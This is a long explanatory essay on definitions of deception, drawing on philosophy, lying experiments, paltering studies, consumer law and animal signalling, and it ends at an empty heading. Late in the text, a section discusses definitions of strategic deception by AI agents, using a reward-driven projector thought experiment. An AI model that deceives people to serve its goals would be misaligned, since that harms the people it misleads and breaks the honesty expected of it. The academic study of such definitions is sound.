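Most of these senders probably didn't deceive anyone. Receivers followed the message 72% of the time, so most of those who told the truth hoping to be disbelieved will have helped the receiver by mistake. Sutter acknowledges that he measures the intention to deceive, not whether the deception succeeds.

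It is also unclear whether all of them had that intention. Some may have told the truth on principle while expecting the receiver not to believe it. Others may have wanted to help but expected the receiver to misread them, or may have thought the receiver would choose B whatever the message said. To find out, Sutter repeated the game with teams of two or three people and filmed the senders' discussions. Of the 52 teams that sent the true message, 37 expected the receivers to choose B. In 34 of these, someone argued that the truth would earn the team more because the receivers wouldn't believe it. The other three teams wanted to avoid lying.

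This is good evidence about the teams but weaker evidence about individual senders, who expected the receiver to follow their message in about 70% of cases, compared with 44% for teams. Some teams noticed that the reasoning could continue forever, since receivers who expected a double bluff should believe the message after all. Every team that discussed this sent the true message anyway.

Sutter points out that the trick depends on there being only two options. If B distrusts A and can cross only by bridge or ferry, A can send B to the ferry by recommending the bridge. If a tunnel is also open, B might take that instead. Several experiments have used a version of this game. A later one, *Punishing liars*, added a third option that was worse for both players, partly to discourage this kind of deception. In *Measuring lying*, Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia accept that senders' expectations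 make the game a problematic measure of lying.

Later studies have used Sutter's wider definition. Vorsatz, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2021), in *Masculinity and Lying*, ran a similar game with 168 men. Men with more masculine faces were more likely to send true messages, but they were also more likely to send a true message expecting the receiver to disbelieve it. Counting true messages alone would have made them look more honest than they were.

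Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, scanned the brains of 34 senders as each played 90 games. When senders told the truth expecting disbelief, much the same brain network was active as when they lied. Volz and colleagues conclude that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive. However, one area in that network, the right temporo-parietal junction, is associated with thinking about other people's minds. The activity might therefore show only that senders were working out what the receiver would believe, which they could do without wanting to deceive anyone.

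### Paltering in negotiations

Rogers and colleagues tested how well paltering works when the listener does trust the speaker. In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the buyer planned to develop it commercially. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

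| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant. It is less clear how much of the false belief the palter created, because the sellers already knew that the buyer's firm built housing and the experiment had no condition in which the buyer declined to answer. The palter may have mainly stopped sellers from giving up a belief they already had. That would still be deception under Carson's definition, which includes causing someone to persist in a false belief.

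In another experiment, 98 pairs negotiated over similar land by online chat, and the researchers told some buyers to palter and others to be honest. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers in the paltering group made $1.6 million more profit. But 15% of pairs in that group failed to reach a deal, compared with 2% in the honest group. When the researchers included the failed negotiations, the difference in profit disappeared. A fifth of buyers in the honest group also paltered, despite their instructions.

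People seem to find paltering easier to justify than lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start. One group chose between telling the truth, with a 30% chance of a sale, and lying, with an 80% chance. The other group chose between the truth, also with a 30% chance, and a palter about how well the car had started in the cold, with a 60% chance. In the second group, 71% chose to palter, while 55% of the first group chose to lie, even though the palter was less likely to produce a sale than the lie.

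People misled by paltering judge it more harshly than those who do it. In the chat experiment, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but sellers rated it at 2.8 after learning what the buyers had known. In a further experiment, 255 people imagined paltering to a buyer who rightly suspected engine trouble. They rated their own behaviour as less ethical if the buyer had asked whether the engine had problems than if the buyer had only mentioned the suspicion, although the palter replaced a true belief with a false one in both versions.

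FORRT's *Artful paltering*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of this work and records it as successful. The replication comes from *Eleven years of student replication projects*, in which Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) collected 176 replications by students in a graduate course and judged 49% of them successful. The student repeated an online experiment in which 155 people had rated a buyer who paltered about as unethical as one who lied, and again found no significant difference. This is only modest support, because an experiment can miss a difference that exists. The replication also didn't test whether palters mislead people or earn money.

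Francesca Gino co-wrote *Artful Paltering*. After other researchers questioned the data in some of her papers, her co-authors began to report who had collected the data for their joint work. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the paper's other four authors say she was involved in collecting data only for a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth doesn't know. In that survey, 52% of the executives said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied. None of the experiments described here depends on that survey.

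### Two mistakes that cancel out

A palter gives someone a false belief through what it implies. A partial correction can also give someone a false belief, even if it implies nothing false, because the person already has a second mistaken belief. This happens in a version of the crossing case where B's two mistakes cancel out.

Including the value of B's time, the bridge costs B €70 and the ferry costs €80. The ferry's cost is €30 for time and €50 for the fare, which passengers pay on arrival. B thinks the time costs €60 and the fare €20, which also adds up to €80, so B rightly plans to take the bridge. A then tells B how long the ferry really takes but doesn't mention the fare. B now expects the ferry to cost €50, takes it, and loses €10 compared with the bridge.

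| Cost of the ferry | Actual | B's belief before | B's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Fare | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 50 |

B had two false beliefs about the parts and now has one, but B also has a new false belief about the total. Whether A has deceived B depends on which belief we look at. A hasn't deceived B about the time. B was already wrong about the fare, and A only let that mistake continue. But B was right about the total until A spoke, and A wanted B to get it wrong, because B would take the ferry only if it seemed to cost less than 70.

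By the traditional definition, A has therefore deceived B about the total, and correcting B's mistake about the time doesn't change that. Chisholm and Feehan would find three of their eight kinds of deception here, because B gains a false belief about the total, loses a true one, and keeps a false belief about the fare that A could have corrected.

The evidence condition is slightly harder to apply, because A supplied only part of the evidence. B worked out the new total from A's true statement and B's own mistake about the fare. But A made the statement so that B would do this sum, which seems enough to meet the condition. For Cohen, it matters what else A communicated. A communicated nothing false by saying only how long the ferry takes, but adding "So the ferry will be cheaper for you" would be an ordinary lie.

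A definition based on accuracy can give either answer, depending on how we define the states. Suppose B gives each mistaken figure a credence of 0.9 and each correct figure 0.1, and treats the time and the fare as independent. If each combination of time and fare is a state, A's correction makes B's credences over the four states slightly more accurate, lowering the Brier penalty from 1.65 to 1.62. So by Fallis and Lewis's test, A hasn't misled B. But if we define the states by the total cost, which might be 50, 80 or 110, B's credence in the correct total falls from 0.82 to 0.10, and the Brier penalty rises from 0.05 to 1.62. By the same test, A has misled B badly.

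Looking at the total seems more sensible, because B chooses a crossing by comparing totals and A used this. Skyrms's definition also counts the correction as deception if A does this regularly, because A gains at B's expense and the correction raises the probability of a false state in which the ferry is both quick and cheap. But as with the three cups, that rise doesn't by itself show that A has misled B.

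Partial corrections can also do harm by accident. Suppose your kitchen clock is ten minutes fast and you think your train leaves ten minutes later than it does. You will arrive on time. If a friend who knows nothing about the train sets the clock right, you will miss it. Your friend has given you a false belief about how long you have left, but hasn't deceived you by the traditional definition, because she didn't intend to.

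### True beliefs produced by false means

A speaker can also use a false statement to give someone a true belief. Augustine, in *On Lying*, imagines a man who knows that there are robbers on a road and wants to keep a traveller away from it. The traveller distrusts him and will believe the opposite of whatever he says. So the man says there are no robbers, and the traveller avoids the road. Augustine compares him with a second man, who wants a distrustful traveller to be robbed and so truthfully says that there are robbers. That traveller takes the road. The second man uses the same strategy as Pavel.

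Augustine asks which of the two men has lied, and shows that the answer depends on the definition:

| A lie is something said by a person who wants to... | Man who protects the traveller | Man who wants the traveller robbed |
|---|---|---|
| say something false | Lies | Doesn't lie |
| deceive | Doesn't lie | Lies |
| do either | Lies | Lies |
| do both | Doesn't lie | Doesn't lie |

He treats this question separately from the question of which man did wrong. He notes that in other circumstances a truth might harm the hearer and a falsehood might save him. He doesn't choose among the four definitions, but recommends saying only what you believe and want others to believe, which avoids lying under any of them.

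The protective man hasn't deceived the traveller about the robbers, since the traveller now rightly believes that they are there. But the traveller believes this because he thinks the man was trying to send him into danger. The man relied on that false belief and reinforced it with his statement. He has therefore deceived the traveller about his motives.

The same distinction applies to planted evidence. Suppose a police officer knows that Tom committed a murder but can't prove it, so she puts one of his hairs at the scene. The jury convicts him. The jurors' belief that Tom is guilty is true, but their belief that he left the hair there is false. The officer has deceived them about the hair but not about who committed the murder.

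This doesn't make the deception trivial, because the jurors' true belief that Tom is guilty depends on their false belief about where the hair came from. If they discovered its real source, they might acquit a guilty man. Many philosophers would also say the jurors don't know Tom is guilty, because their belief, though true, rests on fake evidence. As with the cost of the ferry, an accuracy test depends on what we include in the states. If the states specify only who committed the murder, the hair makes the jurors' beliefs more accurate. If they also specify how the hair got there, the test can count the jurors' mistake about it.

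Sometimes the false belief is so close to the true one that it is easy to confuse them. In an example by Annette Barnes, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a real rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden but rarely comes out. Alyce puts a fake rabbit there so that Evelyn will think she is seeing a rabbit whether or not the real one comes out. Evelyn sees the fake and phones Alyce to say she is looking at a rabbit in her garden. Evelyn is right that there is a rabbit in the garden, but wrong that she is looking at it.

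A false statement can even lead someone to the truth without deceiving them about anything. In Krstić's *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive*, a murderer called Tony is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police arrive. Pinocchio wants to give him away but is afraid that Tony will hurt him. Pinocchio knows the police are aware that his nose grows when he intends to lie, but Tony doesn't know about it. Pinocchio tells the police that Tony isn't in the house. His nose grows, and he expects them to work out that he is lying, why he is lying, and where Tony is. Unlike Augustine's traveller, they aren't meant to form any false belief about the speaker's motives.

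Krstić uses the case to argue that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. One objection is that Pinocchio does intend to deceive Tony, who will think that the police have been fooled. Krstić therefore offers another version in which Tony, the murderer, is somewhere else and so isn't there to be misled. Artie believes that he blushes whenever he lies, and only then, and that the police know this. He tells them where Tony has gone and adds that Tony definitely didn't commit the crime, hoping that his blush will show them that Tony did.

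Another objection is that a lie has to be an assertion, and Pinocchio and Artie haven't really asserted anything because they don't want the police to take their word for it. Krstić rejects this, but the objection affects only whether they lied, and they didn't try to deceive the police either way.

### Correcting someone for your own benefit

Finally, suppose A corrects B completely, but only for the money. With a new toll, the bridge now costs B 90 in all. The ferry still costs 80, but B thinks it costs 110, because B knows the fare is 50 but thinks the time costs 60. A tells B the time costs only 30. B takes the ferry, saves 10 and has no mistaken beliefs left about the ferry's cost.

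When agent A benefits from correcting agent B's false belief about a cost, most accounts don't count the correction as deception, because they require something besides a benefit to A, such as a false belief in B or harm to B. A's message leaves B with no false belief about the cost, and B is better off for it.

A might still deceive B about A's motives. If A says, "It makes no difference to me which way you go," B may believe that A is just being kind. That would be a separate deception, and B would still be right about the ferry.

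## Whether the deceiver must intend it

A hopes to profit in all five variants of the crossing case, so this hope alone doesn't make A a deceiver. The traditional definition requires an intention to cause a false belief, while the functional definition replaces intention with benefit.

### Belief, action and gain

A wants the false sign to make B believe that the bridge is closed, so that B will take the ferry and A will earn the fare. In other cases, A has only some of these three aims.

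| What A does | Aims to give B a false belief | Aims to change what B does | Aims at A's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts up the false sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closes the bridge in front of B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tells B, who is already on the ferry, that the bridge is closed, so that B won't regret paying | Yes | No | No |
| Rents a roadside board to a film crew, who hang a "closed" sign on it for a scene | No | No | Yes |

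Under the traditional definition, only the first aim matters, so A deceives B with the false sign and with the remark on the ferry. This seems right. If the film crew's sign sends B to the ferry, A earns the fare as well as the rent, but B's mistake is an accident. The remark on the ferry is deception even though it earns A nothing.

In a harder case, A tries a different ferry notice each week and keeps the one that sells the most tickets, without asking why it works. The notice A keeps has a red bar across a drawing of the bridge. The painter added the bar as decoration, but travellers take it to mean that the bridge is closed. A wants people to pay to take the ferry, but doesn't intend them to believe anything about the bridge. Yet their false belief is no coincidence, because A would have dropped the notice if nobody had misread it. A is therefore deceiving travellers by the functional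 definition but not by the traditional one.

It can also be unclear whether someone is aiming at a false belief. A may close the bridge at night only to avoid interruption, but still be sure that B will blame an accident. Philosophers sometimes call a foreseen side effect like this "obliquely" intended. Krstić (2023) argues that many lies that seem to lack an intention to deceive do have one, and that in some cases it is oblique.

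Counting every foreseen false belief as deception would make the definition too broad. Someone who lectures to three hundred people can be certain that a few will misunderstand, but doesn't deceive them. A better test is whether the plan depends on the false belief. The false sign fails if B doesn't believe it, but closing the bridge works even if B knows who did it, as long as B can't get it reopened. Some computer scientists define intention with a similar test.

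### Deceiving by accident

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Leonard Linsky, Annette Barnes, Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul among those who think deceiving is always intentional. Raphael Demos, Jonathan Adler, and Chisholm and Feehan think it can be inadvertent or mistaken. On their view, Steffi deceived Paul inadvertently with her remark about "Lewis and the Christians", and mistakenly when she passed on her own mistaken belief about Friday's talk. Philosophers who require intention say she only misled him.

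Ordinary usage gives each side some support. "You deceived me" is normally an accusation, and Paul would probably withdraw it if he learned that Steffi had believed what she said. But people also say that the light deceived them, and "I deceived you without meaning to" sounds odd rather than contradictory.

A better argument for requiring intention is that simply dropping the requirement has absurd results. Chisholm and Feehan's full definition covers letting someone remain without a true belief, even unintentionally. By that definition, your neighbour would be deceiving you about a distant earthquake by never thinking to mention it, and so would everyone else who knew about it and could have told you.

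The main argument against requiring intention comes from self-deception. If deception has to be intentional, people who deceive themselves must intend to, but then they would know about their own plan and the plan shouldn't work. Krstić argues that dropping the requirement creates a different problem, because it allows people to deceive themselves by pure accident. His solution is that something is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, so deception can be unintended without being accidental. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same idea to deceiving other people.

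On this view, intention is only one way of ensuring that a false belief is no accident. This explains why the film crew's sign differs from the notice with the red bar, even though A doesn't intend a false belief in either case. It also explains why Steffi didn't deceive Paul, since neither of her remarks had the function of misleading him.

### What the deceiver must believe

Suppose an honest ferry operator puts up a "closed" sign because the bridge is closed. The operator wants B to believe the sign, take the ferry and pay. A wants the same things when putting up the false sign, and would be just as pleased if the bridge were closed. The only difference is that A knows the bridge is open. Most deceivers, like A, want someone to believe something but don't need it to be false. A practical joker, who wants the victim to be wrong, is an exception.

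The traditional definition therefore needs a separate condition, that the deceiver knows or believes that the belief is false. Van Fraassen's example of Michael, who convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe without having any view about it, suggests that this condition is too strict. Barnes uses the example of a fake rabbit to make the same point. When Evelyn phones to say she is looking at a rabbit in her garden, Alyce can't tell whether it is the real one or the fake.

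In Barnes's story, the real rabbit rarely comes out, so Alyce should be fairly confident that Evelyn is looking at the fake. Many people would say that Alyce believes it. The example works better if the real rabbit is often in the garden, so that Alyce has no opinion about which rabbit Evelyn is looking at. If Evelyn is in fact looking at the fake, it still seems that Alyce has deceived her.

Alyce's case is then clearer than Michael's. Neither believes that the other person is wrong, but Alyce made false evidence and meant Evelyn to think it was real, while Michael only claimed more than he knew.

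Carson's definition covers both of them, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim. But suppose Michael thinks there is a 60% chance that the bridge is safe, and tells Gertrude flatly that it is. At 99% he would be speaking honestly, and at 50% he would be in the same position as in the original example. It isn't obvious at what point between these he starts to believe the claim and so stops being a deceiver.

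### Reckless and unintended deception in law

English law used to treat people like Michael as reckless. Section 15 of the *Theft Act 1968* made it a crime to obtain property by deception, which it defined as "any deception (whether deliberate or reckless) by words or conduct". Someone was reckless if they realised that what they were saying might be untrue. So if Michael had charged Gertrude for his assurance that the bridge was safe, he could not have argued in his defence that he had no view about it. Steffi would not have been reckless, because it never occurred to her that she might be wrong about Friday.

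This wording doesn't define deception, because it uses the word itself. It establishes only that a deceiver need not know that the claim is false. Michael had pretended to know something he didn't. Courts also dealt with the reverse case, convicting a car seller named King who had altered the mileage reading and then said he didn't know whether it was correct.

Parliament repealed this section of the *Theft Act 1968* in 2007 and replaced the deception offences with a general offence of fraud. A person can commit fraud by dishonestly abusing a position of trust, intending to make a financial gain or cause a financial loss, even if nobody believes anything false.

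Consumer law goes further than recklessness. Under the policy statement of the US Federal Trade Commission, the FTC (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

- It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

Neither condition mentions what the seller intended. The practice also need not have misled anyone yet, whereas under the traditional definition, deceiving someone requires actually misleading them. Australian law is similar. Its main provision on this, quoted in Australian Contract Law's *Australian Consumer Law*, bans business conduct that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be. The regulator, the ACCC, tells businesses that it doesn't matter whether a misleading statement was intentional.

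The FTC uses the word "reasonably" to exclude some accidents. It quotes an earlier decision about people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A bakery doesn't deceive them by using the name, even if it knows a few such people exist. But misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to count as deception.

Intention still counts as evidence. If a seller meant a statement to be understood in a particular way, the FTC presumes that it was reasonable for consumers to understand it that way. If the seller meant to imply a claim, the FTC infers that the claim matters to consumers.

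A's notice with the red bar would probably be deceptive under this standard, since many reasonable travellers misread it. So would an advertisement for a useless remedy, even if the seller sincerely believes in it. The FTC treats advertising without a reasonable basis as deceptive, because most factual claims in advertisements imply that the seller has grounds for them. The same reasoning applies to Michael, who gave Gertrude the impression that he had some reason to think the bridge was safe.

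These standards are only weak evidence about what deception is. A regulator mainly wants a misleading notice removed, and travellers lose just as much whether or not A meant to mislead them. So it makes sense for a regulator to ignore intention, even if calling A a deceiver would be unfair.

The FTC does consider what sellers could gain by misleading customers. If a product is cheap, easy to judge and often bought, the FTC is more cautious about bringing a case, because a seller who wants customers to come back has little reason to mislead them. Biologists use similar reasoning about animals.

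### Benefit instead of intention

A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* sometimes flashes the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*. When a *Photinus* male flies over to mate, she eats him. She probably has no intentions about his beliefs, but the signal isn't a random mistake, because females that attract more males get more to eat.

Fallis and Lewis argue that this kind of benefit, like intention, explains why it is no accident that the receiver ends up misled. They accept that it is usually better to define a phenomenon without explaining why it happens, but they think deception is an exception because only the explanation distinguishes it from merely misleading someone.

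Skyrms measures benefit by comparison with the case where the receiver knows the truth. Fallis and Lewis use another mating game to show that this comparison doesn't exclude accidents. In this game, the female is equally likely to be terrestrial or amphibious. Each cell lists her payoff first, then the male's.

| State | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
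| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

The females have three signals, which they use with these probabilities:

| State | "Terrestrial" | "Amphibious" | Neutral signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Amphibious | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The male responds to each signal in the way that is best for him on average:

- After "terrestrial", his credence that she is terrestrial is 3/4 ÷ (3/4 + 3/8) = 2/3. Dry land is worth 6.7 to him and the beach 6, so he chooses dry land.
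- After "amphibious", he is certain that she is amphibious and chooses the water.
- The neutral signal leaves his credences at 1/2 each. The beach is worth 6 and the other places 5 each, so he chooses the beach.

When an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", the male's credence in the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the signal misleads him. She gets a payoff of 4, and would have got 0 if he had known the truth. He gets 0 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition, a female who does this regularly is deceiving him.

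But she would have got 12 by sending the neutral signal. The average payoff for amphibious females is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5, which is more than the 4 that the misleading signal earns. Skyrms usually assumes that a signal becomes more common if it earns more than the average in its state, and less common if it earns less. The misleading signal will therefore become rarer, so natural selection doesn't explain why females send it.

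Selection might favour the females' whole strategy, even though it doesn't favour this one signal. Fallis and Lewis reply that this depends on what the females did before. If they always revealed their type, they averaged 6, so the strategy above, which averages about 8.3, would be an improvement. If they always sent the same signal, the male always chose the beach and they got 12, so switching to the strategy above would be a mistake. Skyrms's definition gives the same answer in both cases.

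In another of their examples, females send signals that are deceptive by Skyrms's account but earn less than they would by being completely honest. Terrestrial females signal "terrestrial" four times in five and "amphibious" otherwise, and amphibious females use each signal half the time. The females' average payoff is 5.8, compared with 6 if they always revealed their type.

### Benefit through equilibrium or selection

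Fallis and Lewis conclude that Skyrms chose the wrong comparison. They suggest two better ways to show that a misleading signal is not accidental: it may be part of an equilibrium, or selection may be making it more common. This table compares the new game with two earlier ones, the one with mixed signals and the one with only the signals X and Y. In each case, an amphibious female sends a misleading signal.

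| | New game | Mixed signals | Signals X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her payoff from the misleading signal | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Her payoff if the male knew the truth | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Average payoff for amphibious females | 4.5 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Part of an equilibrium? | No | Yes | No |
| Effect of selection on the signal | Rarer | No change | More common |
| Deception for Skyrms? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception for Fallis and Lewis? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

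The game with X and Y best supports interpreting benefit in terms of selection, because the females send the misleading signal more often because it benefits them. The mixed signals are less convincing, since being part of an equilibrium explains only why the misleading signal isn't eliminated. Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that there are several ways to benefit, which don't always coincide, and that they can't yet say exactly when a misleading signal is no accident.

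Godfrey-Smith suggested a different replacement for intention. He counts a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine the signalling system by becoming more common, as lies would if everyone told them. Fallis and Lewis apply this test to the mixed signals, and it misclassifies both. Amphibious females honestly signal "amphibious" 7/9 of the time. If they did so more than 8/9 of the time, the males would start taking them to the water, so the test counts the honest signal as deceptive. It doesn't count the misleading signal as deceptive, because males would still go to the beach even if amphibious females always sent it.

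Defining deception by benefit instead of intention excludes some cases of human deception. If a boy breaks a window and blames the wind, and his parents believe him, he has deceived them, even if they would have laughed about it had he told the truth and lying left him worse off. It is deception because he meant to mislead them. Fallis and Lewis admit that signalling games may not capture people who deceive without benefiting, but argue that people typically mislead others because they gain by it.

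The benefit account may also count too much as deception. Suppose a healer sincerely believes in a useless remedy and keeps recommending it because patients believe him and pay. Healers with less attractive remedies have gone out of business. His claims mislead people, he benefits, and the benefit explains why he still makes them. By the functional definition, he deceives his patients, but many people would say that he is as mistaken as they are.

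### Deception as mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte define deception by its function, without reference to benefit. They treat it as a kind of mimicry, in which a mimic partly copies a model. Some harmless snakes, for example, have the coloured rings of venomous coral snakes. The function of the rings is to put a predator in the same mental state as a real coral snake would. That state is false, because the predator takes a harmless snake for a dangerous one, so this counts as deception.

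A deceptive function can come from natural selection or, for human statements, from the speaker's intention. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky, he was copying the way an honest person makes a true denial. The thing copied doesn't have to exist. One caterpillar looks like a snake but not like any particular species, and a liar can use a sentence nobody has said before.

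This account includes deceivers that don't send signals, such as a stick insect that fools birds by looking like a branch. Krstić also argues that a functional definition is better than one based on signals because it covers such cases. His version requires that something both has the function of misleading and actually misleads. Artiga and Paternotte's definition requires only the function, so a stick insect could count as deceptive even if no bird ever looked at it.

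The account also gives a more natural answer about the firefly. Once the false mating signal is well established, a male can infer from it only that one kind of female or the other is nearby. This is true, so Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal isn't deceptive by their test, even though it seems deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte can say that the male's mental state represents a mate, because his response to the flash evolved for finding mates. The state is then false when the female is a predator. This answer depends on a theory of what simple mental states represent, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right.

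Camouflage is a borderline case. If a bird has concluded that there are no moths on a tree trunk, a well-camouflaged moth deceives the bird by maintaining that false belief. If the bird hasn't considered the question, the moth only keeps it ignorant, which Artiga and Paternotte don't count as deception. Bacteria are also a difficult case, because they exchange signals but can't be deceived if they have no mental states. Artiga and Paternotte reply that bacteria may have some minimal form of cognition. If they don't, their signalling may only look like deception because it benefits one side and harms the other.

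A's notice with the red bar also seems to count as deception on this account, if A's trial and error can give it a function the way natural selection does. The notice partly copies a real closure sign, and A keeps it because travellers respond as they would to a real one.

The account is less clear about deliberate human deception. The function of the coral snake rings includes causing a false belief, because the snake is harmless. But A would be happy for the "closed" sign to be true. If the function has to include the falsehood, it is doubtful that even the false sign is deceptive. If it's enough that a signal has the function of causing a belief and the belief is false, then Steffi deceives Paul when she passes on her own mistake about Friday. The obvious way to separate the two cases is that A knew the sign was false, while Steffi thought she was telling the truth. But that brings back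 the condition about what the deceiver believes, and with it the question of whether Michael deceived Gertrude.

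## What the deceiver must know of the other's aims

In the false sign example, B likes the bridge best and the ferry second. This ranking lets A predict that B will take the ferry. It also means that B loses by taking it, and that A has got in the way of something B wanted. In other cases, only some of these three things are true.

### Predicting the response

Sobel distinguishes lying, deception and damage by how much each depends on the audience. People can lie to a listener who doesn't understand them. To deceive, they need some idea of how the listener will interpret what they say. Only damage, which means leading the listener to a worse decision, depends on what the listener wants.

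So A can deceive B about the bridge without knowing where B is going, as long as B can read the sign and has no reason to doubt it. To count on B taking the ferry with the sign alone, A must also know that the ferry is B's second choice. If B's second choice were the tunnel, B would go there whether the sign was false or the bridge was really closed. Similarly, in the fruit example, agent 1 could count on agent 2 eating the banana only because agent 2 preferred it to the pear. A would not need to know B's ranking if A also closed the tunnel and B had to cross.

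The strength of B's preferences matters too. With the earlier payoffs, B takes the ferry if a sign lowers B's credence that the bridge is open to 1/6. Now suppose B has arranged to meet a friend on the bridge, so that crossing it is worth 9 instead of 3. After the same sign, the bridge has an expected value of 1.5 for B and the ferry only 1, so B keeps walking to the bridge. A gains nothing, even though the sign has misled B just as much as before.

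Someone can also know exactly what another person wants without deceiving them. Cohen describes a man who manipulates a woman's emotions to make her like him. She comes to believe some false things as a result, but he didn't intend her to. Cohen calls this manipulation that causes false beliefs, and denies that it is deception.

### The unseen observer

In one thought experiment, the deceiver doesn't know that another agent exists. A projector shows a lifelike image of a teapot because it gets a reward for doing so. It has a rule against showing false images to anyone watching, but it has no information that anyone is. An observer hidden behind a screen sees the image and believes there is a teapot in the room.

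By the traditional definition this isn't deception, because the projector has no intention about anyone's beliefs. A definition written for artificial agents gives the same answer. According to Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, an entity strategically deceives another agent if:

- its behaviour makes the other believe something false, or stops the other from learning the truth
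- it believes the truth itself
- it behaves this way because it wants the other to be wrong and expects the behaviour to have that effect.

Berger uses "believes" and "wants" broadly, for any internal states that guide behaviour in the right way, so even a thermostat has beliefs and wants in a very limited form. The projector fails the last condition because none of its internal states are about the observer. None of the conditions requires the deceiver to know what the observer is trying to do.

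Berger argues against looser definitions, including one by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which requires only that the behaviour causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the entity's goals. On Dung's definition, whether the projector deceives depends on what it is rewarded for. If it is rewarded for the image alone, the observer's mistake is an accident, like B's mistake about the film crew's sign. But if a shopkeeper has set the reward to arrive whenever a visitor reaches for the teapot, the projector keeps showing the image because people fall for it, even though it has no information about people.

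The second version is deception under Dung's definition and the functional definition, but not under Berger's. It is certainly deception by the shopkeeper, who knows about the visitors. The projector is an odd deceiver, since its own rule would stop it as soon as it detected the visitors. Berger's definition seems better for picking out agents that plan to mislead, which is its purpose. It is less useful for fireflies, where there is no shopkeeper and natural selection alone has matched the signal to what the males are looking for.

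### Whether the other must lose

Under Skyrms's definition, a deceptive signal benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, explains why biologists often include a clause like this. Suppose an animal has only one alarm call for leopards and eagles. When it calls because of a leopard, the probability of an eagle given the call also goes up, which is misinformation by Skyrms's test. But the caller has no more specific signal to use, and the listeners are better off for hearing the call. Requiring harm to the receiver keeps the call from counting as deception, and nobody has to decide exactly what the call means.

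The clause also excludes white lies. In Birch's example, a student asks whether his essay is the worst in the class, and his teacher falsely says no. He may be better off, but she has still deceived him. Fallis and Lewis reject the clause partly because of white lies and partly because the receiver's loss, unlike the sender's benefit, doesn't explain why the sender sends the signal.

Skyrms himself thought that little depended on the clause. He suggested calling the cases without a loss "weak deception".

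But the clause also excludes the alarm call. Fallis and Lewis can drop it because they also replace Skyrms's test for misinformation. By their accuracy test, neither the alarm call nor the empty cup misleads anyone. Birch objects that this test also excludes the firefly, which biologists regard as a central example of deception, and that biologists could hardly apply it in the field. So a definition can safely drop the clause only if it excludes honest but ambiguous signals in some other way.

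White lies also call into question the requirement that the sender benefit, which Fallis and Lewis keep. They count a benefit to the sender's genes as a benefit to the sender, so an animal could deceive its relatives for their own good at some cost to itself. The requirement still excludes a teacher who lies to comfort an unrelated student and gains nothing by it.

The student may still have lost something. Fehige and Wessels argue that most people, most of the time, want not to have false beliefs, and want this for its own sake. If a person's welfare consists in getting what they want, a false belief is itself part of a harm, even if it never leads to a bad decision. But this does little to support Skyrms's clause. If the clause means that the receiver must lose overall, the student's relief may still outweigh the harm. If any loss is enough, the clause excludes hardly any cases, because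 almost everyone who is deceived loses something.

### White lies among birds

Birch thinks a good definition should at least allow for white lies among animals, because biologists who rule them out in advance won't look for them. Slightly simplified, his definition has four conditions:

- The signal gets the receiver to do something.
- The receiver does it because it pays in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it pays in the actual one.
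- The sender sends the signal as part of a regular strategy.
- Natural selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of what the receiver's response achieves in the actual situation.

Deception doesn't require the sender to gain or the receiver to lose. The firefly's flash counts as deception because the male flies towards it for a reason that holds only when it comes from a mate, which is that doing so benefits him. The shared alarm call doesn't count, because running for cover helps whether the danger is a leopard or an eagle.

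Birch's example of a helpful deception comes from the southern pied babbler, a bird that lives in family groups in the Kalahari. Adults make a purring call when they feed nestlings. By 14 days old, the nestlings associate the call with food and beg when they hear it, especially if they are hungry. They learn this faster if researchers play recorded purrs at every feeding. Once the young have left the nest, adults also purr without offering food in the minutes after an alarm call. The young come to them, and so move away from the predator.

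According to Birch, the young birds come because purring has meant food, not because coming has saved them from predators, so the adults deceive them for the young birds' own good. He is more cautious about calling this altruistic, because that would require some disadvantage to the adult, such as a risk of attracting the predator, and nobody has measured one. Biologists also don't normally count helping one's own offspring as altruism.

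The argument is weakest in its claim about why the young birds come. Those that approached a purring adult after an alarm presumably survived more often. If this has made babblers readier to follow the call, they come partly because doing so helps them survive when a predator is nearby, and the call isn't deceptive by Birch's own second condition. The experiments with recordings show that each nestling learns to connect purring with food, but they don't rule out that escaping predators played a part in the evolution of the response.

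### Which mistakes do harm

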